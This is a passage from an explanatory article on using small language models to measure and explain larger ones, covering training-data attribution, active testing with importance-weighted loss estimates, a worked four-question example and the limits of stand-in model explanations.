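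Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry also tried to trace a model's performance on individual images back to its training examples. In one set of tests, scores from image models up to 1,000 times smaller than the target predicted the effects of changing the training data almost as well as the target's own scores. But even the target's scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with the actual effects, so the smaller models had little accuracy to lose.

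These experiments come closest to testing the claim that a large model behaves as it does because of its training data. However, the "large" language model in Khaddaj and colleagues' study has half as many parameters as the largest GPT-2. The correlations also concern average losses after training on text, so they don't show how GPT-4's later training on human feedback changed its answers.

### Letting a small model choose the questions

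A small model can help measure a large one even if its predictions about the large model are wrong. Suppose researchers want to know a model's average loss on 10,000 questions but can pay experts to write correct answers to only 200. In active testing, the researchers use a small model to pick the 200 questions likely to be most informative, rather than picking at random, and then put those questions to the large model.

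*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to select test questions for a large one, favouring those with a high expected loss for the large model, estimated by comparing the two models' predictions. A version that needs less compute favours the questions on which the small model is most uncertain, so the researchers run the large model only on the selected questions.

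Choosing hard questions would normally make the large model look worse than it is. Berrada and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to questions that had a high chance of selection. In the simplest case, with N questions and a single draw, a question chosen with probability q counts as:

estimate = loss / (N × q)

The table uses four invented questions. The large model's losses on them are 1, 1, 2 and 8, so the true average is 3. Each cell gives the chance of choosing a question, then the estimate if that question is chosen.

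| Question | Large model's loss | Good small model | Random choice | Poor small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 10% → 2.5 | 25% → 1 | 40% → 0.6 |
| Second | 1 | 10% → 2.5 | 25% → 1 | 30% → 0.8 |
| Third | 2 | 20% → 2.5 | 25% → 2 | 20% → 2.5 |
| Fourth | 8 | 60% → 3.3 | 25% → 8 | 10% → 20 |
| Average estimate over many draws | | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All three methods give 3 on average. To find the average, we multiply each estimate by its chance of coming up and add the results. The q cancels, leaving loss / N for each question, and these terms add up to the true average. This works for any small model, as long as every question has some chance of being selected.

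A poor small model makes a single estimate less precise, but doesn't push it consistently above or below 3. With the good model, the estimate is always between 2.5 and 3.3. With the poor one, it can be as low as 0.6 or as high as 20, which is worse than choosing at random.

When researchers draw M questions without repeating any, the weight for the mth question becomes:

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

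They multiply each loss by its weight and average the results. If every remaining question is equally likely to be picked, q is 1/(N − m + 1), all the weights equal 1, and the formula gives an ordinary average.

Berrada and colleagues tested this on tasks such as classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. When Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters chose the questions, error fell by a median of 32% compared with random choice. The 7-billion-parameter model worked well even when the target was ten times its size. Llama 2 models also chose useful questions for Gemma 3, so an older model can help test newer ones. The benefit shrank on harder exam questions and disappeared in the most difficult setting.

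The correction can't fix wrong labels in the test data. In one case, active testing did badly when the 70-billion-parameter Llama chose film-review sentences to test a model of the same size. Llama favoured sentences that the tested model seemed to get badly wrong, and many of those were mislabelled. Removing the mislabelled sentences solved the problem.

### When the small model's errors reach the result

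An alternative method skips the correction and averages the small model's predictions of the large model's loss on all the questions. If the small model predicts losses of 1, 1, 2 and 2 on the four questions above, the estimate is 1.5, half the true value, and repeating the calculation doesn't change it. In Berrada and colleagues' tests with fixed small models, this method did clearly worse than the reweighted one in all but one setting.

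Most explanations that rely on a stand-in model can be wrong where the stand-in differs from the larger model. If Qwen relies on a sentence that GPT-4o doesn't, an explanation of GPT-4o based on Qwen's attributions names the wrong sentence. Running Qwen on more altered copies makes its attributions more precise but doesn't correct the error. The cipher study had less of this problem because it used GPT-2 only to estimate text probabilities and measured GPT-4's accuracy from GPT-4's own answers. Errors in GPT-2's probabilities could still distort the pattern.

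Reweighting could also make some explanations safer. Researchers estimating Shapley values, for example, could use a small model to choose some of the orders in which to add the parts of a text, run only those orders on the large model, and reweight the results. The attributions would then be right on average even if the small model were poor, although they could be noisier than attributions from randomly chosen orders. Berrada and colleagues didn't test this use, and it would still require many queries to the large model.
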